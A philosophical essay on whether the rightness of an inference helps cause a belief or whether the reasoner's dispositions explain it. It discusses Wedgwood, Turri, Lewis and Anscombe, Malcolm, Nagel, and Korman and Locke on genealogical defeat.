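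Many explanations also don't depend on who is right. We can explain why the boy wrote 115 by his disposition when tired, and why he wrote 125 the next day by his disposition when rested, without deciding which disposition fixes the meaning of "plus". Both 27 plus 45 and 27 quus 45 are 72, so the habit that explains why he wrote 72 doesn't have to distinguish them. But explaining why he *believes that 27 plus 45 is 72* is harder, because he can't believe that unless he means addition. We haven't yet explained what he means in terms of his dispositions in a way that someone like Guardo would accept.

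### Belief as a disposition to reason

Ross and Schroeder hold that a disposition to treat something as true in one's reasoning, the kind they found in the sandwich example, is essential to believing it. In practical reasoning, you treat something as true if you compare your options as you would if you supposed it to be true. Renzo, for example, ignores the possibility that the scanner at the station will reject his ticket, so he treats it as true that the scanner will accept it. If he instead allowed for a 0.0001 chance of having to buy a second ticket, the slower train would cost him $4.5002 on average and the express $3.0003. He would still take the express, but he would be treating it as only very probable that the scanner will accept his ticket.

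Ross and Schroeder think this account explains why a person who believes something false is *wrong* about it. If it stays dry, someone who merely gave rain a probability of 99% can say that they never took a stand, but someone who believed it would rain can't. On Ross and Schroeder's account, the believer was disposed to reason as if it would rain, and that way of reasoning didn't fit the world.

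Someone who explains beliefs by dispositions seems to need a way of describing those dispositions without norms. "Treats it as true that it will rain" contains the word "true", but it describes a person in the same way whether or not it rains. Ross and Schroeder have a theory of when beliefs are rational, but they add it after describing the disposition. They regard belief as a shortcut that has to balance good conclusions against the effort of reaching them. They suggest that a set of beliefs is rational only to the extent that it comes from procedures that strike this balance well. A person could therefore have the disposition even if their procedures strike the balance badly.

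Other philosophers doubt that belief requires such a disposition. Suppose all of a woman's reasoning takes place in one small region of her brain, which a surgeon then removes. She still remembers that Liège is in Belgium, says so when asked, and is surprised by a map that puts it in France. She still seems to believe this, though she can no longer reason and so has no disposition to use the belief in reasoning.

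We might reply that she *would* treat it as true if she reasoned. But if this means only that she doesn't both reason and fail to treat it as true, the same holds of a stone, which never reasons. If it means that she couldn't reason without treating it as true, it is false even of ordinary believers, who may be sleepy, forgetful, or hesitant because a lot is at stake. And if it means that she treats it as true in the nearest situation where she reasons, a counterexample is a sleeping man whose false beliefs are corrected by a wizard whenever he is about to reason. While asleep, the man believes that Liège is in France, but he would never reason from that belief.

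These cases are too strange to threaten the more modest claim that people with beliefs *normally* have such dispositions, and that claim is enough to explain what ordinary people do. But even if believing simply were a disposition to reason, there would be a difficulty in using beliefs to explain reasoning. Suppose we ask why Renzo treated it as true that the express would be on time when he compared the trains. "Because he believed it" would then mean that he was disposed to treat it as true, which raises the dormitive virtue problem again.

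Hempel's answer about magnets helps here too. If we infer from Renzo's choice of train that he believes the express will be on time, and use this belief to explain why he told his brother not to wait for him, we could have been wrong. Ross and Schroeder say only that the disposition is at least part of the role of belief, so their account allows for an underlying state that produces the disposition. But anyone who simply identifies the belief with the disposition has to avoid counting the same thing twice, once as a belief that goes into the reasoning and again as the disposition that operates on that belief.

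Normativists run a similar risk. If nobody grasps "and" unless they are disposed to infer that the cat is asleep from "the cat is black and asleep", then the validity of the inference helps to explain what grasping "and" is. It doesn't follow that validity explains why a particular child drew the conclusion this afternoon. She has been disposed to draw it since she acquired the concept, and we still need to know what made her think about the cat.

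## Whether the rightness of a step can help cause it

Omar and Leila have applied for similar jobs at the same firm, and both have heard that a red stamp on the envelope means rejection. Each gets an envelope with a red stamp. Leila concludes that she hasn't got the job. Omar's thought that the stamp is red frightens him badly, and when he is frightened he expects the worst about everything. He comes to believe that he hasn't got the job, and also that his car won't start.

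Leila and Omar both have premises that entail the conclusion, and in both cases the premises cause the belief. But only Leila has reasoned her way to it. A clap of thunder would have had the same effect on Omar as his premises did. His belief comes from a deviant causal chain, like the answer of the boy who remembered 72 Mill Lane, except that Omar's premises entail his conclusion.

A natural suggestion is that the premises' support for a conclusion has to be connected to their causing it. On this view, Leila's premises led her to her conclusion *because* they supported it, whereas the support made no difference in Omar's case. If so, the rightness of a step can help cause it, and an account of Leila's dispositions that leaves out the rightness is incomplete.

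### Wedgwood's causal argument

Wedgwood (2006), in *The normative force of reasoning*, offers a solution to the problem of deviant chains on which certain normative facts are causes. His book *The Nature of Normativity* (2007) adds much of the detail. Taken together, they suggest this argument:

1. Reasoning is a causal process, in which one mental event, such as considering some premises, causes another, such as accepting a conclusion.
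2. Not every process of this kind is reasoning, because the first event may cause the second in a deviant way.
3. What makes the process reasoning is that the thinker forms the new belief because her earlier mental states make it rational for her to form it.
4. It is a normative fact that those states make the belief rational.
5. So in reasoning, a normative fact helps to cause a belief.

In this argument, a step is correct if the thinker ought to make it, or at least may rationally make it. This doesn't depend on truth, so Leila's step is just as rational if the rumour about red stamps is false.

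The argument depends mostly on the third premise. One could object that Leila responds only to her two beliefs, that the stamp is red and that a red stamp means a rejection, and not to any fact about what is rational. McPherson's *Unnatural Normativity?* reports Wedgwood's reply that a rational thinker doesn't always infer q when she believes p and "if p then q", because sometimes she should give up one of the premises instead. If Leila remembers that the firm rang yesterday to offer her the job, she should doubt the rumour. Many other things could also defeat the inference, such as learning that the post office stamps everything red on Fridays. Each of them makes the inference irrational, and Wedgwood thinks that a rational disposition has to be sensitive to that common feature. Leila could instead have a separate disposition for each defeating condition, but then it might be a fluke that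 she had them all, and what she did as a result might not count as rational thinking.

But a disposition can be unified without being sensitive to anything normative. A good driver brakes for children, dogs, fallen branches and patches of ice. She doesn't need a separate habit for each, because she brakes for whatever she thinks she might hit or skid on. Perhaps the phone call and the Friday stamps similarly both affect Leila by making her less sure of a premise, whether or not she ought to be.

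Wedgwood also grants that one may in principle be able to specify every rational disposition in terms of beliefs, intentions and other such states, without normative terms, although the specification would be extremely complex. McPherson thinks this concession is important and points out that it conflicts with Wedgwood's original claim that rational dispositions can't be specified without mentioning normative properties. It also leaves open that being rational just *is* having those complex dispositions. If Leila's disposition can be specified without normative terms, that specification should be enough to distinguish her from Omar, whose belief doesn't depend on any such disposition.

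McPherson offers a harder case than McGee's for Wedgwood's claim that grasping a concept requires rational dispositions. Athena used the word "or" normally until a logician convinced her that one may infer "p or q" only if one accepts both p and q. With practice she loses her old habits and follows the new rule, which she can defend with clever but fallacious arguments. McPherson thinks she still means *or* and is deeply misguided about it. If so, Athena can reason with *or*, and we can explain what she does with it, although she lacks the general disposition that would make her use of it rational.

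### Rational by whose lights?

Lenman (2010), in *Uggles and Muggles*, attacks the third premise more directly. Wedgwood claims that we often form a belief or other attitude "precisely because" our earlier mental states make it rational. Lenman would concede at most that we form it because those states make it rational *by our own lights*. He says this requires no facts about norms, only facts about our lights, which he takes to be the passions that our normative judgements express.

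He argues from an imagined planet called Ug, whose inhabitants, the Uggles, love nothing more than inflicting pain on harmless creatures called Huggles. Uggles reason well enough about facts and means to their ends. They admire any colleague who invents a new torture, and they still do after reflecting on it as fully as they can. We can understand why an Uggle chooses to hit a Huggle harder, but nobody on Earth would say that the Uggle chose it because it was the thing to choose. The explanation must therefore depend on what Uggles value rather than on what is valuable.

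This seems right about choices, but it is less convincing about inferences. Lenman's Uggles are bad only at valuing things, and he allows that creatures whose factual reasoning was as crazy as the Uggles' values might not be intelligible as thinkers at all. A defender of Wedgwood could therefore give up the claim for admiration and keep it for logic. Even then, as Lenman says, it follows only that we can't interpret creatures whose thought makes no rational sense to us. This limits which minds we can explain, but it doesn't make rationality one of the causes at work in those minds.

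### Normative causes and naturalism

Wedgwood argues that his account is compatible with plausible versions of naturalism, roughly the view that the mind is part of the natural world, even though a normative fact that causes beliefs may sound like something science could never detect. According to McPherson, Wedgwood's book holds that normative properties and mental properties are part of each other's natures. We can't say what a belief is without mentioning standards of rationality, or what those standards are without mentioning states such as beliefs and plans. Neither kind of property reduces to physical properties, but a thinker's physical properties necessitate both. If beliefs can cause things, so can the normative properties that are part of their nature, and every effect still has an underlying physical state. As with the hot pan that burned the cook, the presence of a lower-level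 cause is not by itself an objection to the higher-level one.

It is harder to explain why the physical properties necessitate the normative ones. Schroeder, in a review also called *The Nature of Normativity*, imagines someone wondering why Max's concept *ought* refers to what it does. If the answer is that certain inferences are rational for Max, that person will want to know why those inferences, rather than others, are rational for him. Wedgwood answers that Max's physical properties necessitate that they are, and that this necessity depends partly on contingent facts about the actual world. He therefore has to deny a principle most philosophers accept, that whatever is possibly possible is possible.

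On Wedgwood's view, McPherson explains, two worlds could have exactly the same physical description even though only one contains pain, so long as both are different enough from ours. Many people can imagine this. But McPherson can't believe that two worlds could be alike in everything physical and everything anyone feels, yet differ in whether it is wrong to cause a certain pain. Nor can he believe that two such worlds could differ in whether somebody is thinking about logic. The *ban on co-possibility* is his name for the claim that such pairs of worlds can't both be possible.

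If we accept the ban, something has to explain it. McPherson argues that Wedgwood can explain it only by saying that the nature of each normative property determines which non-normative conditions are enough for it. Normative properties would then be reducible by Wedgwood's own definition. Normative facts could still be causes, since a reducible property can cause things, as the pan's temperature does. But the rationality of Leila's step would not be an extra cause missing from a full natural description of her.

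### Turri on manifesting a disposition

Turri, in *Believing For a Reason*, agrees with Wedgwood that reasons are causes. He gives the example of Butch, a butcher who can judge the weight of a piece of meat by eye as reliably as a digital scale. Butch sees by eye that a slab weighs about 25 pounds, and he also sees the same weight on the scale, but he forms his belief for only one of these reasons. Turri thinks that something must explain why only that reason makes a difference to what Butch believes, and his explanation is that only that reason caused the belief. A reason that merely *would* have produced the belief makes no difference to it, just as a baseball pitcher who sat in the clubhouse all game made no difference to his team's win, even if he would have pitched and won had the starting pitcher been unavailable. This counts against Schönherr's suggestion that a mere disposition to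 sustain a belief can take the place of a cause.

Turri explains the difference between deviant and ordinary causation without appealing to normative facts. In one of his examples, a baby knocks a glass of orange juice to the floor and it breaks. In another, a woman knocks over a glass carafe, and Turri catches it because glass is fragile. Both outcomes happen because the glass is fragile, but only the breaking *manifests* the fragility. Similarly, when a microwave oven heats a cup of water until it boils, the boiling manifests the oven's power to boil water. But suppose the microwaves instead set fire to a badly insulated wire, and the fire spreads and boils the water. The oven's power to boil water still helps cause the boiling, but the boiling doesn't manifest that power.

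Turri applies the distinction to belief. A *cognitive trait* is a disposition or habit of forming or keeping beliefs in certain circumstances, such as trusting what people say. On his account, you believe something for a reason if and only if the reason causes your belief in a way that manifests at least some of your cognitive traits.

Leila's belief passes this test, because she is in the habit of drawing such conclusions. Omar's belief is harder to classify. Expecting the worst when frightened is a habit of forming beliefs, so some cognitive trait of his is at work. Turri discusses an objection based on a similar case, in which a man called Al believes that he sees Sylvia, becomes so nervous that he spills hot tea on his leg, and then believes that he is in pain. The last step, from the pain to the belief that he is in pain, manifests a trait. But Turri says that the trait must link the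 reason itself to the belief, not just operate somewhere along the chain, and Al has no tendency to take Sylvia's presence as a sign that he is in pain. Similarly, Omar didn't take the stamp as a sign of anything when he panicked.

The cognitive traits don't have to be good. Turri includes the habit of denying the antecedent, which is the fallacy of inferring "not q" from "if p then q" and "not p". Suppose Petra, a third applicant, gets an envelope with a blue stamp and concludes that she got the job. Her premises don't support this, since the firm may send some rejections with blue stamps. But unlike Omar, she did reason from her premises.

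Petra's case is a serious problem for Wedgwood's third premise. Her earlier beliefs don't make her conclusion rational, so their making it rational can't have caused it. Yet she differs from Omar, probably in the same way that Leila does. Wedgwood could say that his premise applies only to good reasoning and that bad reasoning counts as reasoning because it resembles the good kind. But Petra most obviously resembles Leila in having taken the colour of the stamp as a sign of her result and in tending to draw conclusions in that way, which is already part of Turri's account.

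Turri's account also implies that people can believe things for strange reasons. In another of his examples, a random malfunction in Wilt's brain makes his belief that the lettuce has wilted cause a belief that the Patriots will win twelve games. The lettuce isn't Wilt's reason for the second belief, but Turri thinks it quite plausibly would be if Wilt were regularly disposed to trust such a connection. That seems right, since people do believe things for reasons this poor, including Turri's juror, who decides by tossing a coin that the defendant is guilty.

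### A breakdown on the way

A neurological malfunction in the middle of an inference is a problem for both theories. Suppose Leila thinks about her premises and starts to draw the conclusion, but the activity in her brain sets off a brief malfunction that, by luck, leaves her with the belief she was about to reach.

This seems no more a case of reasoning than Omar's. But Leila's brain began the process because she has a rational disposition and her premises triggered it. If the rationality of a step can ever cause anything, it helped to cause this belief. So it isn't enough for Wedgwood to say that she formed the belief because it was rational. He must add that the rationality caused it in the right way, but "the right way" was what he set out to explain. A disposition theorist who said only that Leila's disposition caused the belief would have the same problem.

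Turri can reply that the malfunction is like the fire in the microwave, since the outcome happens because of Leila's disposition but doesn't manifest it. He doesn't define manifestation, but treats it as a notion we already understand well enough to sort cases, and says we still learn something by connecting reasons with causes and dispositions. This defence is fair but gives little guidance in difficult cases. If the same "malfunction" had completed every inference she had made since childhood, it would be tempting to say that this was simply how her brain drew conclusions.

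The single malfunction and the lifelong one differ in how regularly the process works and how far it depends on the premises she starts from. The inference is equally rational in both, so what excludes the single malfunction doesn't seem to be a further normative fact about the step.

### Competence

A person can believe something for a reason without believing it rationally. In *Doxastic Rationality*, Wedgwood discusses Turri's case of a thinker who believes p and "if p then q" and infers q, but only because she has an insane disposition to infer any conclusion from any two premises. If this thinker, Vera, also has a red stamp, her belief that she hasn't got the job rests on premises that entail it, and her disposition caused the belief in its usual way, but she would have inferred just as readily that Lisbon is in Sweden.

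Wedgwood compares this with Aristotle's distinction between doing a just act and acting justly. A mayor who repays the town's debts only because a swindle he is planning requires it does a just act but doesn't act justly. To act justly, one must manifest a disposition that non-accidentally tends to result in just acts. Wedgwood proposes that, similarly, a belief is rationally held when it manifests a disposition that non-accidentally tends to produce attitudes that it is rational for the thinker to have. Leila's belief meets this condition and Vera's doesn't.

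This makes rationality a *competence*, a disposition that we identify by its success in getting things right in suitable conditions. For Wedgwood, success means having rational attitudes, whereas reliabilists such as Alvin Goldman care about how often a process leads to true beliefs. Wedgwood also lets competence come in degrees. Suppose one disposition is certain to produce attitudes that are 80% rational, while another has an even chance of producing attitudes that are 90% or 60% rational. The first is more rational because the second has an expected rationality of only 75%, even though it sometimes does better.

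On this middle position, dispositions explain beliefs, but the dispositions that matter are those that tend to get things right. The position explains well why Leila has a belief *that it is rational for her to have*. Her belief came from a disposition that usually produces rational beliefs, so its rationality is no accident, whereas Vera's was rational only by luck. Any such explanation, for either woman, has to say which beliefs are rational, because the rationality of her belief is part of what is being explained.

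But if we ask only why Leila believes that she hasn't got the job, the success of her disposition seems to play no part in the explanation. Wedgwood specifies a disposition by a function from stimuli to responses. For the disposition to use modus ponens, the stimulus is considering an argument of that form, and the response is accepting it. Someone who had never heard of rationality could use this description to predict what Leila will infer. Wedgwood says that it probably doesn't matter exactly how rational dispositions work, as long as they tend non-accidentally to produce rational attitudes, and that many may be quick rules of thumb. So "rational disposition" seems to group together mechanisms that may have little else in common. Similarly, a good bread knife is one that cuts bread well, but the knife's edge, serrated or straight, explains a particular slice.

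Saying that Leila is "competent at logic" predicts how she will handle arguments that nobody has yet seen her consider, and does so better than a list of the inferences she has already made. A defender of competence may answer that the group is therefore more than a convenience. But the prediction works because competence at logic implies accepting valid arguments and rejecting invalid ones, and we can say which arguments are valid without saying which ones people ought to accept. The normative word is much harder to replace where nobody can write down what the competence requires, as with judging how far to trust a rumour, though even there it may stand for a pattern that isn't normative.

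### Exercising a capacity

Deviant causal chains in action raise the same issue. In an example of Davidson's, a climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would rid him of both. The thought so unnerves him that his hands loosen and the other man falls. He had a reason to let go, and the reason caused his grip to loosen, but he didn't let go intentionally. According to Blake-Turner's survey of work on belief and action, causal theorists in both fields have begun to appeal to dispositions to solve this problem.

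Michael Smith thinks that explaining an action requires three elements: a desire, a belief about how to satisfy it, and the agent's exercise of a capacity to be instrumentally rational. This is roughly a capacity to put one's aims together with one's beliefs about how to achieve them. The climber has the capacity, but he doesn't exercise it when his hands loosen.

Hempel's pattern of explanation also adds to the agent's situation a statement that the agent was rational, but the climber shows that this pattern is incomplete. Suppose the climber is thoroughly rational and ruthless, and that any rational agent with his aims and beliefs would let go. All of Hempel's premises are then true, and they give us good grounds to expect that he will let go. But nervousness loosens his hands before he can act on his reasons, so the premises don't explain why they loosened. Hempel needs to say that the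 climber's rationality influenced what he did on that occasion, not merely that he was rational.

This correction does little to help Dray's side. The climber didn't exercise the capacity when he slipped, but letting go was just as appropriate to his aims then as it would have been a second later. An opponent of Hempel could say that we can identify the capacity only by what it is rational to do. Perhaps so, but that returns us to the question of how to describe competences, which Smith's third element doesn't settle. That somebody exercised the capacity is a fact about what happened in them, and Hempel could add that fact to his pattern without giving up anything he said about norms.

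Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder's account of acting for reasons sounds closer to Wedgwood's. On their view, the agent's attitudes must cause the action in virtue of rationalizing it. But "rationalize" could mean only that the action would achieve the agent's aim if the agent's belief were true, which holds for the Uggle with his Huggle as much as for a doctor with her patient. On that reading, the fact that the attitudes rationalize an action can help to explain it even when it isn't an action the agent ought to perform.

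Unlike Turri, Susanne Mantel is concerned with acting for *normative* reasons, which actually count in favour of what one does. She explains this as the manifestation of a competence to act in accordance with such reasons. Something moved the Uggle to act, so in that sense he acts for a reason, but if no real reason favours torture, he isn't acting for a normative one. An account of why he acted can leave out normative reasons, but Mantel's account needs them because it explains what it is to respond to them.

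A more radical view holds that reasoning is a basic power, and that we can't define it as some more basic kind of causation operating "in the right way". When somebody draws a conclusion, the power explains its own exercise. On this view, we understand Leila's belief once we know that she inferred it from her premises. Some who hold this view also think that such a power is normative by nature. For them, the power to add numbers is the power to add them correctly, and we can understand a mistake only as a defective exercise of that power.

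This view explains why nobody has found a satisfactory definition of the right way. But even if we can understand mistakes in adding only by comparison with success, it doesn't follow that success causes the correct answers. We understand a slow clock by comparison with one that keeps good time, but the springs and wheels explain the readings of both. A defender of the view must also say more than that Leila inferred because she can infer. Otherwise the explanation will be as uninformative as the medical candidate's claim that opium causes sleep because it has the power to cause sleep. The natural way to say more is to describe which conclusions she draws from which premises.

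### Two agents alike in every disposition

The clearest evidence that the rightness of a step can cause a belief, over and above the thinker's dispositions, would come from comparing two people who had all the same dispositions, when only one person's dispositions were good. We could then ask whether their beliefs had different explanations. Whether such a pair is possible depends on what "good" means.

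If good dispositions are those that lead to true beliefs, the pair is easy to find. Ines and Greta live in different towns, and each trusts her town hall clock and has had no reason to doubt it. Ines's clock is right, but Greta's is ten minutes slow. Each woman sees the hands at twelve and believes that it is noon. Ines is right and Greta is wrong, and a reliabilist would say that only Ines's way of telling the time is reliable in her circumstances. Wedgwood would say that both beliefs are rational. Either way, the explanation of each belief is the same, that the woman looked at her clock and trusts it. As with Renzo and his train, the truth of the belief only helps explain who catches the bus.

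If good dispositions are those that conform to logic, whether the rightness of a step can help cause it depends on how we describe the dispositions. Suppose people in Ines's town use "P or Q" to mean that at least one of the two is true, while people in Greta's town use it to mean that exactly one is. Each woman means by "or" what her neighbours mean. Both are disposed to move from the sentence "It's raining" to "It's raining or it's windy". The step is valid for Ines but invalid for Greta, because it may be both raining and windy. If we describe their dispositions by the words they use, the women have the same disposition, and it explains why each says what she says. But their dispositions differ if we describe them by what the women believe, because their sentences express different beliefs.

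The case that matters most to Wedgwood's argument involves two thinkers with the same dispositions, evidence, surroundings and history, only one of whom *ought* to reason as she does. McPherson's ban on co-possibility rules out such a pair, because nothing could make one thinker's step rational and the other's irrational. If the ban is right, we can't test for a separate effect of rationality by holding everything else fixed.

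On Wedgwood's view, mental and normative properties depend on each other. He allows that in sufficiently remote worlds, the same physical facts could go with different normative ones. But if a physical duplicate of a rational thinker had none of her normative properties, it would also lack her beliefs, and therefore her dispositions to reason, though its body would make the same movements. Wedgwood thus avoids the objection that rationality makes no difference to what a matched pair believe, but only because his view rules out such a pair.

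Suppose we set all this aside and imagine that the pair exists. Both women look at a red stamp and reach the same belief through the same thoughts and steps. Someone who said the first woman reached it because it was rational, and the second for some other reason, would have to say what the other reason was. Since the women match in everything that led up to their beliefs, whatever explains the second woman's belief is also present in the first, and seems enough to explain hers.

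Real pairs of reasoners match on a few occasions but not in every disposition. Leila and Vera both looked at a red stamp on Friday and inferred from the same two premises that they hadn't got the job. Their beliefs have different explanations, and only one of the beliefs is rationally held. This doesn't show that the rationality makes the difference, because we can find the difference without deciding which of them reasoned well. If we ask both what follows from the premises that eggs are cheap and that Tuesday was windy, Vera will accept any conclusion we suggest, and Leila won't.

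## The reasoner's own view and the origin of the dispositions

An observer can explain Leila's belief without deciding whether she reasons well, but Leila may find this harder. If she accepts that her premises and habits fully explain why she thinks she hasn't got the job, and that the correctness of her reasoning explains nothing, she may wonder whether she should keep believing it. Some philosophers have argued that nobody can accept such an account of their own reasoning without undermining it.

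### Lewis and Anscombe

The best-known argument of this kind is in C. S. Lewis's *Miracles* (1947). Suppose a man thinks that a dog is dangerous. Perhaps he has often seen it muzzled and has noticed that messengers avoid the house, which supports his belief. Or perhaps the dog is black and he has feared black dogs since one bit him in childhood, in which case the explanation discredits his belief. Lewis concluded that no thought is valid if irrational causes can fully explain it. He says we follow this rule when we disregard a man's reports of rats and snakes because he has delirium tremens.

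Lewis then applied the rule to human thought as a whole. If naturalism is true, and nothing exists except nature, then every thought is the product of a system of events that isn't rational. By the rule, all thoughts would then be worthless, including the belief in naturalism.

The rule is plausible in the dog example, but the example doesn't support such a general conclusion. The man's childhood fear would have made him think the dog dangerous whatever it was like. If his belief came from noticing the muzzle instead, events in his brain still produced it, but those events depended on the muzzle.

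The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe replied to Lewis at Oxford's Socratic Club on 2 February 1948. According to Smilde's *What Lewis really did to Miracles* (2011), she also rejected naturalism in Lewis's sense, but thought this was a bad argument against it. She objected that most natural causes are *non-rational*, like the firing of a nerve, and only some are *irrational*, like delirium, which we know produces unreasonable beliefs. She also asked what it could mean to doubt the validity of reasoning in general, when some reasoning is plainly valid and some isn't. Ebadi and Emdadi Masuleh, in *Critical Reread of a Debate*, list a further criticism, that Lewis failed to distinguish different types of "full" explanation.

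This last criticism matters most for Leila. A physiologist who traced every nerve impulse in the man's head could fully explain what caused his belief without giving his grounds for it. His grounds are the muzzle and the messengers, and whether they are good grounds depends on facts about dogs. On Anscombe's view, if someone's reasons for a belief are good and really are his reasons, he is thinking rationally, whatever caused the belief.

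But the phrase "whose reasons they really are" obscures the difficulty about Omar, whose premises only frightened him. We still seem to need some link between Leila's grounds and what happened in her.

Lewis made this his main question when he rewrote the chapter for a new edition in 1960, under the title *The Cardinal Difficulty of Naturalism*. He distinguished two senses of "because". If we say that Grandfather is ill because he ate lobster yesterday, we give a cause of his illness, whereas if we say that he must be ill because he hasn't got up yet, we give a ground for believing that he is ill. A belief needs a cause to occur and a ground to be worth anything, and Lewis asked what the ground has to do with the belief's occurring. He answered that one thought can cause another by being *seen* to be a ground for it.

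*Lecture #3*, a set of lecture notes on Lewis, gives the revised argument a premise that is easier to assess: if the presence or absence of rational grounds has no causal influence on what we infer, our inferences are not generally reasonable. If "rational grounds" means what Leila believes about the stamp, the premise is plausible, but a naturalist can agree that those beliefs influence her. If it means the fact that her beliefs *support* her conclusion, accepting the premise means denying that someone can reason well when only her beliefs and dispositions influence her conclusion, which is the point in dispute.

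Lewis defends the stronger reading by comparing knowledge with hearing. If a bad cold fully explains the ringing in a man's ears, he isn't hearing anything. Lewis thinks that an act of knowing must likewise be determined by the truth that is known, and that if other things fully explain it, it isn't knowledge. But when a man does hear a bell, the state of his inner ear is also enough to explain his sensation. This counts as hearing because the bell put his ear in that state. So even if the state of his ear fully explains the sensation, he may still be hearing something, and to find out we have to ask what caused that state. The comparison suggests that Leila should ask how she came to have her dispositions, rather than whether they explain her belief.

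A bell can shake the air, though, and it is hard to see how an implication could do anything similar. Anscombe thought the new chapter was a real improvement. But in 1981, as Smilde reports, she wrote that Lewis hadn't explored his idea of knowing determined solely by what is known, and that his question about how the grounds for a belief are connected with its occurrence was still unanswered.

### The man on the ladder

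Norman Malcolm (1968), in *The Conceivability of Mechanism*, argued that a complete science of the nervous system would rule out reasons of any kind. He imagined a theory that explains every movement of the human body except those caused by outside forces. Under its laws, an organism of a certain structure would make a certain movement whenever it was in a certain neural state. The laws would include no terms for desires or intentions. Malcolm used the name *mechanism* for the view that such a theory could be true.

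Suppose the wind blows a man's hat onto a roof and he climbs a ladder to get it. We ordinarily explain this by assuming that someone who wants his hat, and believes he must climb a ladder to get it, will climb unless something counteracts this, such as a fear of heights. Malcolm thinks this principle is true because of what "want" means. If nothing whatever stood in the man's way and he still didn't climb, he wasn't really after his hat. Neuroscience therefore couldn't refute the principle. It could at most show that the principle never applies to anybody, and Malcolm argues that mechanism would do exactly that:

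1. If mechanism is true, the man's neural state was enough to move him up the ladder.
2. So he would have moved in the same way even if he hadn't wanted his hat.
3. So his wanting the hat didn't cause his movements.
4. The same holds for all movements, so nobody's wants or intentions ever affect what they do.
5. Wants and intentions that never affected behaviour wouldn't be wants and intentions, so nobody has any.

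Asserting something is an intentional act, so if mechanism were true, nobody could assert it.

Alvin Goldman replied in 1969 that the second step doesn't follow from the first. A neural state can be enough to produce a movement even if the desire is also necessary for it. Suppose that, by a law of nature, people are in this neural state only when they want to climb. Then if the man hadn't wanted his hat, he wouldn't have been in that state, and he would have stayed on the ground.

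Malcolm's second step needs the neural state to be independent of the desire, as his own example shows. A man turns a doorknob and the door opens, but a hidden electric motor opened it at that moment, and turning the knob had no effect on the motor, so we have to say that the man didn't open the door. But the motor would have run whether or not he touched the knob. If Goldman is right, the neural state isn't independent of the desire in this way.

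Malcolm considers and rejects some ways of connecting intentions and neural states. If the intention is identical to a neural state, it should have a location in the brain, and he finds it meaningless to look for one. If the neural state produces both the intention and the movement, it could conceivably have produced ladder-climbing together with the intention not to climb, so that people always did the opposite of what they intended. He rightly calls this absurd, but his own principle about wanting helps to answer the objection. A state that regularly made people climb ladders wouldn't count as an intention not to climb them, so the connection between neural states and intentions can't be as arbitrary as he fears.

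Daniel Dennett replied in 1973 that we can explain something mechanically without assuming either that it is rational or that it is irrational. When we predict a chess computer's move by asking which move would be best, we treat the computer as rational. An engineer who follows the current through its circuits makes no assumption either way. We tend to look for a mechanical explanation of people's behaviour when they are drunk or ill and treating them as rational has stopped working. The drink or illness deprives them of their reason, but because we look for mechanical explanations in such cases, it is easy to think that the explanation does.

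The same mistake would explain why Lewis's rule is appealing. But even if Malcolm were right, his argument would exclude dispositions as well as correctness, just as Moore's exclusion principle would.

### Following and being disposed to infer

In *The Last Word* (1997), Thomas Nagel gives an argument that doesn't depend on causes. He claims that while we are reasoning, we can't replace the thought "it follows" with the thought "I am disposed to infer it". The boy working out 27 + 45 thinks about the numbers. If he asks himself what they add up to and answers only that he is disposed to write 72, he hasn't answered his question. He could then ask whether the disposition is a good one, but he would have to do arithmetic to find out.

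A reasoner cannot treat all his conclusions merely as facts about himself. If he says that they are only what he happens to be disposed to conclude, he presumably thinks that this claim is true and that he has grounds for it. Nagel holds that thoughts about our own psychology always rest in this way on some reasoning that we simply engage in and take to be correct.

This seems right, and it shows that a reasoner needs the notion of correctness. But it concerns what she has to think about her subject matter, and an explanation of why she thinks it can still be about her. Leila can say, "I haven't got the job, because the stamp is red and red means a rejection," and add, "I think so because I heard the rumour and tend to draw conclusions of that kind." Her second statement doesn't compete with her first, just as a man who says it is raining can add that he knows because he looked out of the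 window. It would be very odd for her to say that her premises didn't support her conclusion but she was disposed to draw it anyway. The thesis that dispositions explain her belief doesn't require her to say that.

Nagel wouldn't be satisfied with this. He thinks he follows the rules of logic because they are correct, not merely because his biology makes him. If this is a causal claim, it goes beyond his point about what we can think while reasoning, and it needs the kind of support Wedgwood tried to give. If it states Nagel's reason for following the rules, someone who explains his reasoning by his dispositions can agree with it.

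Leila may still have a worry that Nagel's argument doesn't address. If her habits and what she heard account for her belief, she would have believed it even if the rumour had been false. People sometimes ought to give up a belief when they learn something like this about it.

### Beliefs with a discredited origin

Korman and Locke, in *An Explanationist Account of Genealogical Defeat*, describe a woman, Nysha, who reads in a book that there are monarch butterflies in Namibia and believes it. She then learns that the author made everything up and has never been to Namibia, read about it or spoken to anyone who has been there. Nysha should give up her belief, although she has no evidence that Namibia has no monarchs. What she has learned *defeats* the belief by removing her reason for it.

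Explanationists think that this happens because Nysha learns that her belief lacks the right explanatory connection to the facts. It is hard to say what the right connection is. The simplest proposal is that a belief is defeated unless the believer is entitled to think that the fact believed helps explain it. This would be a serious problem for anyone who explains beliefs by dispositions alone, because if logical and moral facts explain none of our beliefs, anybody with good reason to accept this would have to give up their logical and moral beliefs.

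But Korman and Locke reject the simplest proposal because it would also rule out beliefs about the future. Sonny believes that the sun will rise tomorrow, and tomorrow's sunrise can't explain what he thinks today. An explanationist could instead require that something explain both the belief and the fact. In Sonny's case, the past movements of the earth and sun explain both his belief and tomorrow's sunrise.

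David Enoch has defended moral beliefs in a similar way. Roughly, natural selection gave people values that help them survive, and survival is good, so what people value tends to be good even if its goodness never influenced them.

Korman and Locke have an example that makes this look too easy. Whenever Jack hears that a proton has passed through a cloud chamber, a device in which particles leave visible trails, he automatically believes that there is a streak in the chamber. He then learns that a mad neuroscientist implanted this tendency in him. The neuroscientist knew no physics and just liked the sound of "proton" and "streak". Jack can still say that the proton explains both the streak and his belief in it, but he should stop trusting the belief.

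After further refinements, Korman and Locke propose that a belief is defeated if one isn't entitled to think that the facts one treats as reasons for it support it, given everything else one ought to accept. Nysha's reason was that the book says there are monarchs, which doesn't support her belief once she knows that the author made it up. Sonny's reason is that the sun has always risen, which does support his belief.

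Leila's belief passes this test. She treats the red stamp and its meaning as her reasons, and together they entail her conclusion. If she comes to think that this entailment wasn't one of the causes of her belief, she hasn't learned that there is no entailment. Nysha, by contrast, learned that her reason was worthless. So, at least on this account of defeat, a reasoner can accept that dispositions explain her beliefs without undermining her ordinary inferences.

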